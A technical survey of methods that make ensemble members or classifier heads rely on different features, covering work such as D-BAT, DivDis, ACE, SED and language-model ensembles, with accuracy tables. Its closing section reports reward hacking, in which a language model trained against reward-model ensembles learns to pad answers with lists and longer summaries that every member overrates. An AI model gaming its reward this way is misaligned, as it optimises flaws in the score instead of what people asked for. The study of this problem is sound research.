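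The Office-Home gaps mostly reflect the backbones, since accuracy with ordinary training ranged from 10% to 76% across these six networks. Disagreement added at most about six points, and DivDis lowered accuracy with all three of the strongest backbones. Waterbirds is the better test of diverse heads, because ordinary training failed with every backbone and disagreement sometimes fixed this. Even so, Benoit and colleagues got only 70.5% from DivDis with the ResNet-50 that Lee and colleagues had used to get 82.4%. Benoit and colleagues had turned off DivDis's random image alterations, to match D-BAT, and used a different copy of the dataset.

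Adding more heads usually did not help. With the supervised ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds, the second D-BAT network reached 57.1%, and the third, fourth and fifth reached about 45% each. With two to five DivDis heads on the MoCo-v2 backbone, the best head stayed between 48% and 52%. On a ResNet-50, DivDis did worse with 64 heads than with two, perhaps because averaging the diversity term over so many pairs weakens it. Lee and colleagues did get better results with four heads than with two on the collages, which had four features to find. Waterbirds has one main shortcut and one core feature, so a third head has little left to learn.

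The best backbone can also change with the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups and built two artificial shortcuts that each matched every training label. A plain multilayer network learned one shortcut more readily than the true rule, and a ResNet-18 learned the other more readily than the true rule. When the unlabelled images always contradicted the plain network's shortcut and contradicted the ResNet's half the time, D-BAT reached 89.2% with the plain network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When the two shortcuts swapped roles, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. D-BAT works when the unlabelled images contradict the particular shortcut that its first network has learned, and users rarely know which shortcut that is.

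All ten networks were the size of a ResNet-50 or ViT-B/16, and the pretrained ones were pretrained only on ImageNet-1k. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification* has since applied disagreement training to ImageNet itself.

### Disagreeing only where the heads already differ

Much of this sensitivity arises because D-BAT and DivDis have a rate of disagreement built into them: 100% for D-BAT and, with balanced classes, 50% for DivDis. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, let the user set a lower bound instead. Their mix rate is the share of unlabelled images on which the two features disagree, or one minus the spurious ratio. With two heads, each training step works as follows:

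1. For each unlabelled image, compute p₁(0 | x) p₂(1 | x), the probability that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, and the same for the opposite pattern.
2. For each pattern, select the k images with the highest probability, where k is the batch size times half of the lower bound.
3. Treat the pattern as the correct answer for those images, adding −ln p₁(0 | x) − ln p₂(1 | x) to the loss for the first pattern and the mirror image for the second. Ignore all the other unlabelled images.

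With 64 unlabelled images, each pattern gets three images at a bound of 0.1 and 16 at a bound of 0.5. Training raises the bound gradually from zero. At the start, the heads differ only by accident, but they tend to differ most on images where the features conflict, so each step widens an existing difference. Pushing for confident answers also discourages boundaries that cut through a dense cluster of images, as boundaries based on a mixture of shape and background tend to do. When classes are uneven, a variant selects the most likely image-and-pattern pairs overall, without an equal quota for each pattern.

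Daniels and colleagues prove that the correct pair of heads reaches the lowest possible ACE loss whenever the bound for each pattern of disagreement is no higher than its true rate. Suppose shape and background disagree on 10% of the unlabelled images, and one head reads each feature perfectly and with complete confidence. The D-BAT term is infinite because the heads agree on the other 90%. With balanced classes, the DivDis term is 0.37, compared with 0 for two independent heads. The ACE loss is 0 for any bound up to 0.1, provided the two patterns are equally common. The guarantee is limited because wrong pairs can also reach zero loss. With a bound of zero, any two heads that fit the training labels would do so.

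The experiments compared ACE, DivDis and D-BAT on six completely correlated datasets: two of images built from digits, one of toy points, and versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They varied the mix rate from 0.1 to 1 and measured how accurately the two heads recovered the two features, using test labels to match heads to features. DivDis did best at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at 1, as theory predicts. ACE with a bound of 0.1 beat the others at a mix rate of 0.1 but lost ground as the rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, it beat them at rates of 0.5 and above but did poorly at lower rates. ACE therefore needs a reasonable guess at the mix rate, but unlike the other two, it can be set for data in which the shortcut seldom fails, which is the most likely situation in practice.

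ACE also held up on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, where the correlation is incomplete.

| Accuracy (%) on ordinary Waterbirds | Bird, average | Bird, worst group | Background, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 51.1 | 63.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 33.1 | 68.7 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 67.7 | 72.9 |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9 | 53.9 | 74.0 |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8 | 70.9 | 90.7 |

The last column shows how well one of the heads identified the background, although the training labels did not include it. ACE with a bound of 0.5 separated the two features far more cleanly than DivDis did. D-BAT did badly because its first network learned a mix of bird and background, so the second had no single feature to disagree on. Giving one network background labels raised D-BAT's average accuracy on birds to 89.6%. All of these worst-group scores are well below the 92.9% from last-layer retraining.

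To choose the bound, Daniels and colleagues train with a range of values and keep the highest one before the loss on held-out data gets markedly worse, which should happen once the bound exceeds the true mix rate. This signal was very strong on the artificial images and moderate on the photographs. They set the cut-off for how much worse the loss must get by looking at the test results, and have not checked whether it carries over to other data. ACE is still easier to tune than D-BAT and DivDis in one respect, because its total loss on held-out data, which needs no target labels, tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. For the other two methods, that link depended on the mix rate.

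As with the older methods, ACE's heads can still disagree over something irrelevant, as long as they fit the training labels. To prevent this, Daniels and colleagues suggest penalising differences between the features of training and unlabelled images. They tested only two heads, on ResNet-50 and on BERT, an early language model, apart from a trial on detecting tampered measurements with somewhat larger language models. With M heads and two classes there are 2^M − 2 patterns of disagreement (14 for four heads), and each needs its own share of the unlabelled images.

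## Do heads on one large backbone differ without a diversity penalty?

Heads trained in the ordinary way on one large backbone hardly differ. On a frozen vision transformer, five such heads gave identical answers to about 95% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. Extra training terms can make the heads differ more, and averaging them has raised accuracy on one set of difficult photographs by 3 to 12 points. But the best single head gained almost nothing, and the most diverse set of heads got nearly every image wrong.

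### Five heads with one answer

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, measured how much ordinary heads differ on DeiT-3, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k (also called ImageNet-22k). They froze all but the last two layers, trained those five times on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, and counted how many different classes the five heads predicted for each validation image.

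The five heads gave an average of 1.05 different answers per image, where 1 means that all five agree. Any disagreement raises an image's count by at least 1, so the heads disagreed on at most about 5% of the images. Together they got 14.6% of the images wrong, so all five heads gave the same wrong answer on at least about two thirds of those images.

The heads differed a little more on unfamiliar images, with a count of 1.19 on heavily corrupted photographs and 1.31 on iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs outside ImageNet's classes. Giving each head different training settings raised the iNaturalist count to 1.48 but left the count on ordinary photographs at 1.04.

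### Same features, same labels, same loss

*Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection in Remote Sensing* (Anumasa, Shah and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure diversity collapse. Heads on a frozen backbone receive the same features and labels, minimise the same loss, and differ only in their starting weights.

A linear head's loss has a single minimum, so its starting weights stop mattering once training has run long enough. The near-identical heads on the tumour slides showed this. A head with a hidden layer could reach different solutions from different starting weights. But if the backbone has already trained on the same task, its features line up with the classes, and the easiest solution is probably much the same whatever the head's starting weights.

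Rubinstein and colleagues saw a mild version of this when they used their own method to make heads differ. Heads with two trainable layers detected images from outside the training classes better than heads with one, which the researchers attribute to the one-layer problem having a single minimum. Accuracy was almost the same.

Anumasa and colleagues trained spiking networks, whose units exchange discrete pulses, to classify satellite images. They put five small heads on each frozen backbone and compared ordinary training with a version that blurs about 30% of the images in each batch. In that version, every head learns the labels from the clean images and is rewarded for disagreeing with the other heads on the blurred ones, which carry no labels. They chose blur because independently trained networks disagreed far more on blurred images than on clean ones.

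They judged the heads by how well their disagreement flagged images from a different collection. With three backbones of five heads each, the area under the curve rose from 93.3% to 96.0% for a transformer and from 91.3% to 92.7% for a convolutional network. Accuracy on the familiar images did not improve. This evidence of collapse is indirect because it shows that ordinary heads lacked useful disagreement, but not how often they agreed.

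Separate backbones still brought a gain that extra heads did not. When the researchers scored images by the confidence of the combined prediction, detection with the transformer rose from 94.8% with one backbone to 97.1% with three.

### How SED pushes heads apart

D-BAT and DivDis reward disagreement on unlabelled images from the new conditions, and nobody has an obvious set of such images for ImageNet as a whole. Scalable Ensemble Diversification (SED), the method of Rubinstein and colleagues, uses difficult training images instead. For each batch, it works as follows:

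1. Average the heads' scores for each image and compute the prediction loss ℓₙ of that average.
2. Give image n the weight αₙ = ℓₙ / (average ℓ over the batch)².
3. Pick two heads at random. For each image, take the first head's top class ŷ and compute a disagreement term adapted from D-BAT, −ln [ p₁(ŷ)(1 − p₂(ŷ)) + p₂(ŷ)(1 − p₁(ŷ)) ].
4. Multiply the term by αₙ and by a strength λ, add it to the ordinary prediction loss, and update only the last two layers. The update treats αₙ as a constant.

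The square in step 2 keeps the term weak early in training, when a high loss is poor evidence that an image is difficult. An image with twice the average loss gets a weight of 1 when the average is 2, and a weight of 4 when the average has fallen to 0.5.

The weights matter because the raw disagreement term is largest on easy images. It is 3.9 when two heads both give the label a probability of 0.99, but only 0.69 when both give it 0.5. With an average loss of 0.5, the weights are about 0.04 for the easy image and 2.8 for the difficult one, which makes the weighted term larger for the difficult image.

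On that image the two losses conflict. If one head's prediction moves from 0.5 to 0.9 and the other's from 0.5 to 0.1, the disagreement term falls by 0.50 but the average prediction loss rises by 0.51. The heads split only if the overall weight on the disagreement term is above about 1.

An image can be difficult even when no shortcut conflicts with a core feature. In a 2025 talk, Rubinstein and colleagues listed three kinds of image on which models tend to disagree: images with several valid labels, images where one class is a subtype of another, and images of easily confused classes. In one example from their paper, the label was "cowboy hat", and the alternative answer, "comic book", correctly described the picture's style.

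Comparing only one random pair of heads per batch saves much of the compute. With five heads, an epoch took 53 seconds this way and 585 seconds when all the heads were compared. Rubinstein and colleagues' timings rise to 2,189 seconds per epoch for 50 heads, although they describe training time as independent of the number of heads.

### Accuracy after a shift

The table gives the accuracy of all the heads combined. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-C contains photographs damaged by noise, blur and similar effects.

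| Combined accuracy (%) | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C, mildest | ImageNet-C, most severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One head | 85.4 | 37.9 | 44.7 | 75.6 | 38.5 |
| 5 ordinary heads | 85.4 | 39.9 | 46.3 | 75.7 | 38.6 |
| 5 heads with SED | 85.3 | 43.0 | 48.7 | 77.3 | 40.7 |
| 50 ordinary heads | 85.5 | 38.8 | 45.8 | 75.6 | 38.5 |
| 50 ordinary heads, varied settings | 85.5 | 42.5 | 48.5 | 76.0 | 39.0 |
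| 50 heads with SED | 83.6 | 50.6 | 53.8 | 75.8 | 39.3 |

Fifty heads trained with SED beat fifty ordinary heads by almost 12 points on ImageNet-A and lost about 2 points on standard ImageNet. But the best single SED head, picked on the test images, scored 39.0% on ImageNet-A, against 38.1% for the best ordinary head, so someone looking for one head that relies on the right feature would gain only about a point. The larger gain therefore comes from averaging heads that make different mistakes, the effect that Lin and colleagues described for averaged models.

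It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the disagreement term. With five heads, accuracy on ImageNet-A fell from 42.4% when two heads were compared per batch to 40.3% with four and 37.6% with all five, which is below the ordinary ensemble. This is unexpected because the random pair is meant to estimate the sum over all pairs with less computation, so comparing more heads should not reduce accuracy. The strength of the term may need retuning as the number of pairs changes.

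Alternatively, much of the effect may come from choosing heads at random. Rubinstein and colleagues noticed that the random choice sometimes diversified the heads and improved results even without a disagreement term. That would happen if only the chosen heads trained on each batch, since the heads would then see different images. Training at full scale with the random choice and λ = 0 would settle this, but they give no figures for it.

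The backbone matters too. With a frozen ResNet-18 and one trainable layer, SED and ordinary training gave the same combined accuracy on ImageNet-R, 20.8%.

### Five different answers to every photograph

Rubinstein and colleagues also used disagreement among heads to detect unfamiliar images. Their score is the sum, over all classes, of the highest probability any head gives that class. It is 1 when confident heads agree and 5 when five confident heads choose five different classes.

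The selected version of SED was the one that best separated ordinary photographs from corrupted ones. Its five heads gave an average of 5.00 different answers per ordinary validation photograph. At most one of those answers can be right, so the heads' average accuracy cannot have exceeded 20%. Their combined accuracy was 1.0%.

The heads differ in the errors they make. The disagreement term had overwhelmed the prediction loss, and the heads no longer classified even ordinary photographs correctly, so they cannot represent different valid interpretations of the labels. They were still useful as a detector, because the score averaged 3.98 on ordinary photographs and 4.46 on severely corrupted ones.

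A milder version, chosen to detect images of classes outside ImageNet, had 82.9% accuracy. As the method intends, its heads mostly agreed on familiar images and diverged on unfamiliar ones, giving an average of 1.36 different answers on ordinary photographs and 4.68 on iNaturalist. Because no ImageNet label is correct for the iNaturalist images, we can't tell from this disagreement whether any head had found a better feature.

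Waterbirds is a better test. The best of four heads trained with SED reached 83.5% worst-group accuracy, compared with 76.5% for the best ordinary head and 87.2% for the best DivDis head. DivDis also had unlabelled validation images on which to make its heads disagree, while SED used only the training set. SED can upweight the few training images that show a bird on the wrong background, because these are difficult for a head that relies on background. If bird type and background were completely correlated, the training set would contain no such images.

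### Why diversity terms can hurt large networks

Pushing large networks to disagree usually lowers the ensemble's accuracy on ordinary data. In *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) trained nearly 600 ensembles, mostly of four whole networks, with four different terms that raise or lower the variety of predictions. More diversity improved 73% of the small-network ensembles, but it worsened 61% of the large-network ones and made no significant difference to another 29%. On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s scored 71.5% without a diversity term, 71.1% with a moderate one and 70.2% with a strong one.

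Their analysis starts from an identity:

loss of the averaged prediction = average loss of the members − diversity

Diversity here is the gap between the other two quantities, and is zero when all members make the same prediction. A diversity term helps only if it raises diversity by more than it raises the members' average loss.

Large networks are confident and correct on most images, and on those images, making the members more diverse always raises their average loss by more than it raises diversity. Suppose four networks each give the right class a probability of 0.99, so the loss of their averaged prediction is 0.01. If one drops to 0.6, diversity rises from 0 to 0.02, but the members' average loss rises from 0.01 to 0.14, and the loss of the averaged prediction rises to 0.11. Abe and colleagues found that most of the images on which diversity penalties increased diversity were ones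 that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly. Small networks make more wrong or low-confidence predictions, so they can benefit more from diversity.

SED's results fit this account. Its fifty heads lost accuracy on ordinary ImageNet, where most predictions are right, and gained on ImageNet-A, where a single head is wrong on more than 60% of images. The gain on severely corrupted photographs was only one or two points, so low accuracy alone is not enough for a large gain. SED also concentrates disagreement on images that the heads misclassify or classify with low confidence, whereas Abe and colleagues applied their terms to all the training images. Abe and colleagues suggest that future methods should encourage diversity only where the ensemble would otherwise make a mistake.

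Diversity does not always help when the data shift. Abe and colleagues saw the same harm on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. The shift there is mild and does not make a shortcut predict the wrong label.

Whole networks also begin with more useful variety than heads do, so a diversity term has less to add to them. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) compares the two directly. On CIFAR-100, a single network scored 80.8%, an ensemble of five whole networks 83.3%, and ten ordinary linear heads on one frozen network 80.6%.

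Abe and colleagues evaluated the average prediction of all the ensemble members, which suffers when one member gets worse, whereas a user who plans to choose one head can tolerate bad ones. They also left out penalties on features and gradients, so they did not test the gradient penalty.

### Repelling heads in weights or in predictions

Steger and colleagues tested whether a repulsion term helps heads on a frozen backbone, and what the term should act on. For linear heads, repelling the weights closely resembles the gradient penalty, except that they measured the distance between weight vectors instead of the angle.

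On CIFAR-100, repelling the heads' weights made little difference to accuracy or to detection of out-of-distribution images. Heads with and without repulsion scored within about a tenth of a point of each other on most test sets. This is expected, because a frozen feature space has spare directions.

Pushing the heads' predictions apart had a large effect, but whether it helped or hurt depended on the images. The detection figures are areas under the curve, so 50% is no better than guessing.

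| Ten linear heads on a CIFAR-100 network | Accuracy (%) | Detecting house numbers (%) | Detecting textures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary heads | 80.6 | 85.9 | 85.6 |
| Repelled weights | 80.6 | 85.9 | 85.7 |
| Repelled predictions on the training images | 80.6 | 45.8 | 51.5 |
| Repelled predictions on TinyImageNet | 80.5 | 94.3 | 90.4 |

Training the heads to disagree on the training images severely worsened detection, because they then disagreed about familiar images. Training them to disagree on unlabelled images from another collection improved detection, and using shuffled patches of the training images also helped on some test sets. Accuracy stayed the same throughout. The experiment did not include a shortcut, so we cannot tell from it whether any head changed the feature it relied on.

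### Diverse prototypes

A penalty that compares the heads' weights can help when the data for the heads contain counterexamples to the shortcut. To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, replace each linear head with a set of prototypes, one learned point in feature space for each class. The head assigns an image to the class whose prototype is nearest. They train the backbone in the ordinary way, freeze it, and then add 15 such heads one at a time, using three sources of variety:

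- Each head trains on a different random subset of the validation images, with equal numbers from each class.
- A penalty grows when a new prototype points along the same line as an earlier prototype of the same class.
- The earlier heads stay fixed, so each new head has to move away from them.

The prediction is the average over all the heads. With no group labels used to train the heads, worst-group accuracy rose from 77.9% to 94.1% on Waterbirds and from 66.5% to 84.6% on CelebA. It fell from 69.4% to 68.9% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments.

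Most of the Waterbirds gain probably has little to do with diversity. Averaged over four datasets, going from one prototype per class to 15 raised worst-group accuracy by only a relative 3.7%, and going to 40 added nothing. If Waterbirds followed that average, a single prototype would score about 91% on it. The gain that extra prototypes don't explain probably comes from the hidden balancing that Hill and colleagues described, since the Waterbirds validation images are balanced across backgrounds.

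Within that smaller gain, the comparisons favour diversity. When every head trained on the same subset, adding heads soon stopped helping, which To and colleagues take as a sign that the prototypes had become redundant. Training the heads on random subsets clearly improved results, and adding the penalty improved them further. Linear heads trained on random balanced subsets did no better than ordinary last-layer retraining, however many there were. To and colleagues have no theory of why varied prototypes help the worst group.

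### One head per known shortcut

Someone who knows which shortcuts a dataset contains can assign a head to each one. Li, Evtimov and colleagues developed this approach in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* after finding that images often contain several shortcuts at once and that reducing a model's reliance on one can increase its reliance on another.

Their best-known example is a shortcut they discovered in ImageNet. Many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters, and networks treat the watermark as evidence of a carton. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 26.7 points. The watermark also affected CLIP's zero-shot classifiers, and at least one of the datasets used to pretrain CLIP models contains watermarked cartons too.

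Li and colleagues also built UrbanCars, in which both the background and a nearby object predict the type of car. Last-layer retraining with only background labels reduced the drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds from 14.6 to 9.8 points but increased the drop on unusual objects from 11.3 to 13.6. Retraining with only object labels had the opposite effect.

Their remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, trains one head on unaltered images and one head for each shortcut, on images altered to make that shortcut unreliable. For ImageNet, the alterations are added watermarks, painting-style textures and swapped backgrounds. A small classifier learns to recognise which alteration an image resembles, and its output determines the weight given to each head. The heads and the classifier all use the same frozen backbone.

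| Heads on a frozen ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Drop with watermark | Rise on cartons with watermark | Drop with altered texture | Drop with random background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary head | 76.4 | 25.4 | 30 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| One head, altered textures | 75.9 | 25.9 | 36 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| One head, swapped backgrounds | 76.0 | 25.0 | 36 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Four heads, plain average | 75.8 | 17.8 | 36 | 66.5 | 4.8 |
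| Last Layer Ensemble | 76.3 | 6.2 | 10 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

Training on altered textures made the head less reliant on texture but more reliant on the watermark, which stays visible when the style changes. Averaging the four heads removed only part of the reliance on the watermark, because three of them had never learned to ignore it. Letting the extra classifier choose among the heads removed most of it. The same approach also reduced all three weaknesses on a larger vision transformer pretrained without labels.

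The method requires a list of shortcuts and a way to alter each one, so it cannot help with a shortcut that nobody has noticed. For example, nobody had noticed the ImageNet watermark until Li and colleagues found it.

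## Do diversity penalties help when language models are fine-tuned?

The evidence so far is mostly negative. Orthogonal heads raised a fine-tuned language model's average score by about half a point, and a dozen diversity terms for small language models did no better than changing the random seed. The most promising result comes from a disagreement method that detected faked measurements, but it had access to unlabelled examples on which the shortcut failed.

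### Gradients and predictions in text

Tokens (words or pieces of words) are discrete, so a language model has no input gradient in the sense used for images, where a pixel can become slightly brighter. The nearest equivalents are derivatives with respect to the token embeddings or the hidden states, which are the vectors that later layers compute from the embeddings. Most small changes to an embedding produce a vector that doesn't correspond to any token. Two models could therefore have perpendicular embedding gradients and still respond alike to every real sentence, just as two heads on frozen image features can differ only in directions along which the features never vary.

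Different predictions are also harder to define for a language model, which gives a probability to each of tens of thousands of tokens at every position in a text. If one model continues "She sat down on the" with "sofa" and another with "couch", their predictions differ, but not because the models rely on different evidence. Most sentences can continue in several ways, so even a perfect model would have a positive loss, and a high loss on a token does not mean that the model missed something.

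Researchers have mostly applied diversity terms to the weights of classification heads, the hidden states, or the predicted probabilities. There appear to be no published results for a diversity penalty on a language model's embedding gradients.

### A thousand orthogonal heads on BERT

The early case is maximal multiverse learning, which Malkiel and Wolf (2021), in *Maximal Multiverse Learning for Promoting Cross-Task Generalization of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested on BERT-Large. This model turns a text into a vector of 1,024 numbers, and the method puts 1,024 linear heads on that vector. It fine-tunes the backbone and the heads together:

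1. Every head learns the task labels with its own prediction loss.
2. For each class, a penalty adds up the absolute dot products between the weight vectors of every pair of heads, multiplied by 0.005.
3. Every 1,000 steps, a clustering algorithm groups the heads by their recent loss. If it finds more than one group, only the group with the lowest loss survives. The pruning stops once fewer than five heads remain.
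4. At test time, the model averages the scores of the surviving heads.

This is a form of the gradient penalty for linear heads, but the backbone is trainable, so it can satisfy the penalty without giving the heads different evidence. Suppose the heads have perpendicular weight vectors w₁, …, w_M of length 1, and the backbone outputs

h = s (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_M)

Every head then outputs the score s, which depends on a single number in the backbone alone. Malkiel and Wolf note that an earlier version of the method, for images, led to low-dimensional features, which is consistent with this. They use orthogonality to regularise the backbone and never select a head because it relies on different evidence.

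The fine-tuning experiments covered eight language tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The largest gain was on RTE, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, which has only about 2,500 training examples. The models trained on RTE were also tested on three other datasets of the same kind, without further training.

| Fine-tuning of BERT-Large | Average test score, eight tasks | RTE test accuracy (%) | Relative change in accuracy on three other datasets after training on RTE |
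|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.2 | 70.1 | – |
| More dropout (30%) | 83.2 | 74.1 | +9.7% |
| 1,024 heads, no penalty | 83.1 | 70.4 | +0.3% |
| 1,024 heads with penalty, no pruning | 82.9 | 74.2 | +9.5% |
| Maximal multiverse learning | 83.8 | 74.2 | +9.5% |

On RTE, the improvement came from orthogonality, since the heads without a penalty gained almost nothing. But raising the dropout rate worked just as well there, which suggests that the small dataset needed more regularisation. Across all the transfer tests, the method has a modest lead. On the larger of the two sets of test examples, it improved accuracy by an average of 3.0%, against 1.6% for dropout.

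Some of that lead comes from weak models. After training on QNLI, a dataset of questions and possible answers, the method raised accuracy on two large inference datasets from about 60% to 64%. Malkiel and Wolf merged two of these datasets' three roughly equal classes into "does not follow", so always giving that answer would score about two thirds.

### Diversity losses that worked on images

In his doctoral dissertation, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) tried to make networks learn more of the features in their training data without any information about the shift. His experiments range from toy images to language modeling, and he trained all the models from scratch.

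He began with the digit-and-vehicle images of Shah and colleagues. His method trains a small four-layer network in repeated rounds. After each round, it finds the three input directions that each weight matrix amplifies most (the top singular vectors). In later rounds, it removes those directions from every weight update, so the new network cannot use them. In the first rounds, swapping the digit for one from the other class reversed nearly all predictions, while swapping the vehicle changed none. In late rounds, swapping the vehicle caused errors on more than 60% of images, but the networks also made more errors on ordinary held-out images.

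The projection has to account for the structure of each weight matrix. When Yunis flattened the matrices into long vectors and made the updates perpendicular to them, the networks never learned the vehicle. He attributes this to how easily vectors that long can be perpendicular.

The method stopped helping on larger networks. Yunis trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18s on small ImageNet images, using only 10 of the 1,000 classes to save time. He then joined the features of all ten networks and trained one linear classifier on them using CIFAR-100, a different image dataset.

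| Features from | CIFAR-100 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| One ResNet-18 with four times the width | 25.1 |
| Ten networks, different random starts | 29.8 |
| Ten networks, directions removed each round | 30.4 |
| Ten networks, similarity penalty | 35.7 |

The wide network has 181 million weights, more than the ten small ones combined, but its features transferred worse. Removing directions gave almost no improvement over an ordinary ensemble. Yunis suspects that each new network relearned the same features with its units in a different order, which makes the weights perpendicular without changing what the network computes.

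His similarity penalty avoids this loophole. For a batch of images, it builds a table K₁ from one network's hidden features, in which each entry is the dot product of two images' feature vectors, and a table K₂ from another network's features. The penalty, known as linear CKA, is the cosine between the two tables:

CKA = Σ K₁K₂ / √(Σ K₁² × Σ K₂²)

where the sums run over all pairs of images and the features have an average of zero. Reordering the units leaves each table unchanged, so it cannot lower the penalty. To save memory, Yunis trains the networks one after another and compares each with one randomly chosen earlier network per batch.

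The six-point gain over a random ensemble is large compared with the variation between runs, which was about 0.3 points. Some of the gain may come from tuning, since the score is the best from a search over layers and penalty strengths. The test measures the combined information in ten networks, so the gain doesn't show that any single network relies on a better feature.

### The same losses on language models

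For language, Yunis trained six small transformers on BabiStories, a set of stories in simple language, and averaged their predicted probabilities. He compared this ensemble with a single model three times as wide, which has roughly as many weights as the six together. The wider model did slightly better on the stories but had a higher loss on Simple English Wikipedia, which has similar vocabulary but different topics. The image experiments showed the same pattern.

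None of the diversity terms clearly improved on six models that differed only in their random seeds.

| Six-model ensemble | Loss on Wikipedia (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Different seeds only | 7.68 |
| Similarity penalty on hidden states, five versions | 7.69 to 7.72 |
| Reward for different next-token probabilities, three versions | 7.66 to 7.69 |
| Extra weight on tokens an earlier model got wrong, two versions | 7.65 to 7.66 |
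| Extra weight on tokens an earlier model was unsure of, two versions | 7.65 |

Results varied between runs by 0.01 to 0.05, about as much as the best gain of 0.03, and each figure is the best from a search over settings. Yunis also tried giving more weight, token by token, to members that were more confident or that disagreed with the rest, but the result stayed between 7.67 and 7.69.

He tested several explanations for the similarity penalty's failure by changing the penalty, but none of the changes helped. The models might have learned the same features at different depths, so one version penalised only the most similar layers. They might have stored the same information in different tokens, so other versions compared whole-sequence averages or individual tokens. Another version projected the hidden states onto a few random directions that changed at every step.

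The most informative measurement was the similarity of the loss gradients at each layer. With images, the penalty made both the features and the gradients less similar. With text, the hidden states became dissimilar but the gradients stayed as similar as before. Yunis concludes that the language models satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions. He thinks next-token prediction uses so much of a network's capacity that little is left to represent texts in a truly different way, whereas a classifier with few classes has capacity to spare.

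That led him to the terms that act on predictions. Yunis suggests that these failed for a different reason, which is that they reward correct differences and mistakes alike. Upweighting difficult tokens may also lead to the same solution as before, because those tokens already contribute most of the loss. He argues that a better method would find subsets of the data that call for different solutions, without hand-made rules for each problem. This is consistent with Behnia and colleagues' experiments on an artificial language, where the variety of the training text determined what the network learned.

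However, the Wikipedia test is very hard. The ensemble's loss of 7.68 is equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 2,200 tokens, and when all the models predict this badly, a subtle but useful difference between them might not show up. The experiment also leaves out pretraining on varied text, so it is only indirect evidence about fine-tuning a large model.

### Why extra disagreement gains so little

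Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) reached a similar result in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*. Their measure of diversity, the spread, is the same as Abe and colleagues'. Adding a diversity penalty increased the spread at every model size they tried, but it raised the ensemble members' average loss by nearly as much. The combined prediction therefore hardly improved, and they call the penalty pointless.

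The measured spread of ordinary ensembles also falls with model size, in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20. Models ten times larger therefore have 17% to 37% less spread. The rest of a single model's avoidable loss falls faster, so averaging removes a growing share of the avoidable loss.

On ordinary text, most ensembles still had a higher loss than one larger model with the same total number of weights or the same training compute. Some ensembles had a lower loss than the larger model on specialised text such as chess games and formal proofs. This agrees with Yunis's finding that the advantage of ensembles appears on unfamiliar data.

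Fine-tuned models start with much less spread than these ensembles, because they share all of their pretraining. To see what sharing does, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small character-level models together for part of a run, then let copies continue on the same data in different orders. The share of the spread lost was about

0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

where b/T is the fraction of training that the copies shared. Copies that separated halfway lost about 63% of the spread of independently trained models, and the formula gives a loss of about 82% if they separate with a tenth of the run left.

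### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Shared pretraining matters in practice for reward models, which score a language model's responses. Developers usually fine-tune a reward model on pairs of responses where a person has marked the better one, then train the language model to get high scores. This training moves the responses away from the marked examples, and the language model can learn to raise its score through a feature that merely accompanied good responses, such as length. Exploiting the reward model's errors in this way is called reward hacking.

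Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether an ensemble of reward models prevents reward hacking. They pretrained T5, a text model, five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion weights, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text each model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

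The accuracies of the 25 models on ordinary held-out data had a standard deviation of about one point or less. But on both summarisation and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 sampled responses was best. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's top-scoring responses.

The next experiment used ensembles of five to choose among sampled summaries. It then used a larger reward model to measure how often the chosen summary beat one from the original language model.

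| Reward model used for choosing | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One model | 85.3 |
| Five models, same pretraining, different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3 |
| Five models, different pretraining seeds | 90.0 |

The judge was trained on the same preference data as the models it was judging, so it may have shared some of their errors. A separate language model that had not seen those data also favoured ensembles over single models. By its judgements, ensembles whose members had different pretraining did significantly better than the other kind on summaries, but the two kinds did not differ significantly when choosing among dialogue responses.

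Varying the pretraining seed across the ensemble still left important errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a dialogue model against the ensemble, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length, while training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes to some extent, so averaging the members' scores could not help. Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to the models extrapolating in the same way, which leads them to make the same errors on texts far from their training data.

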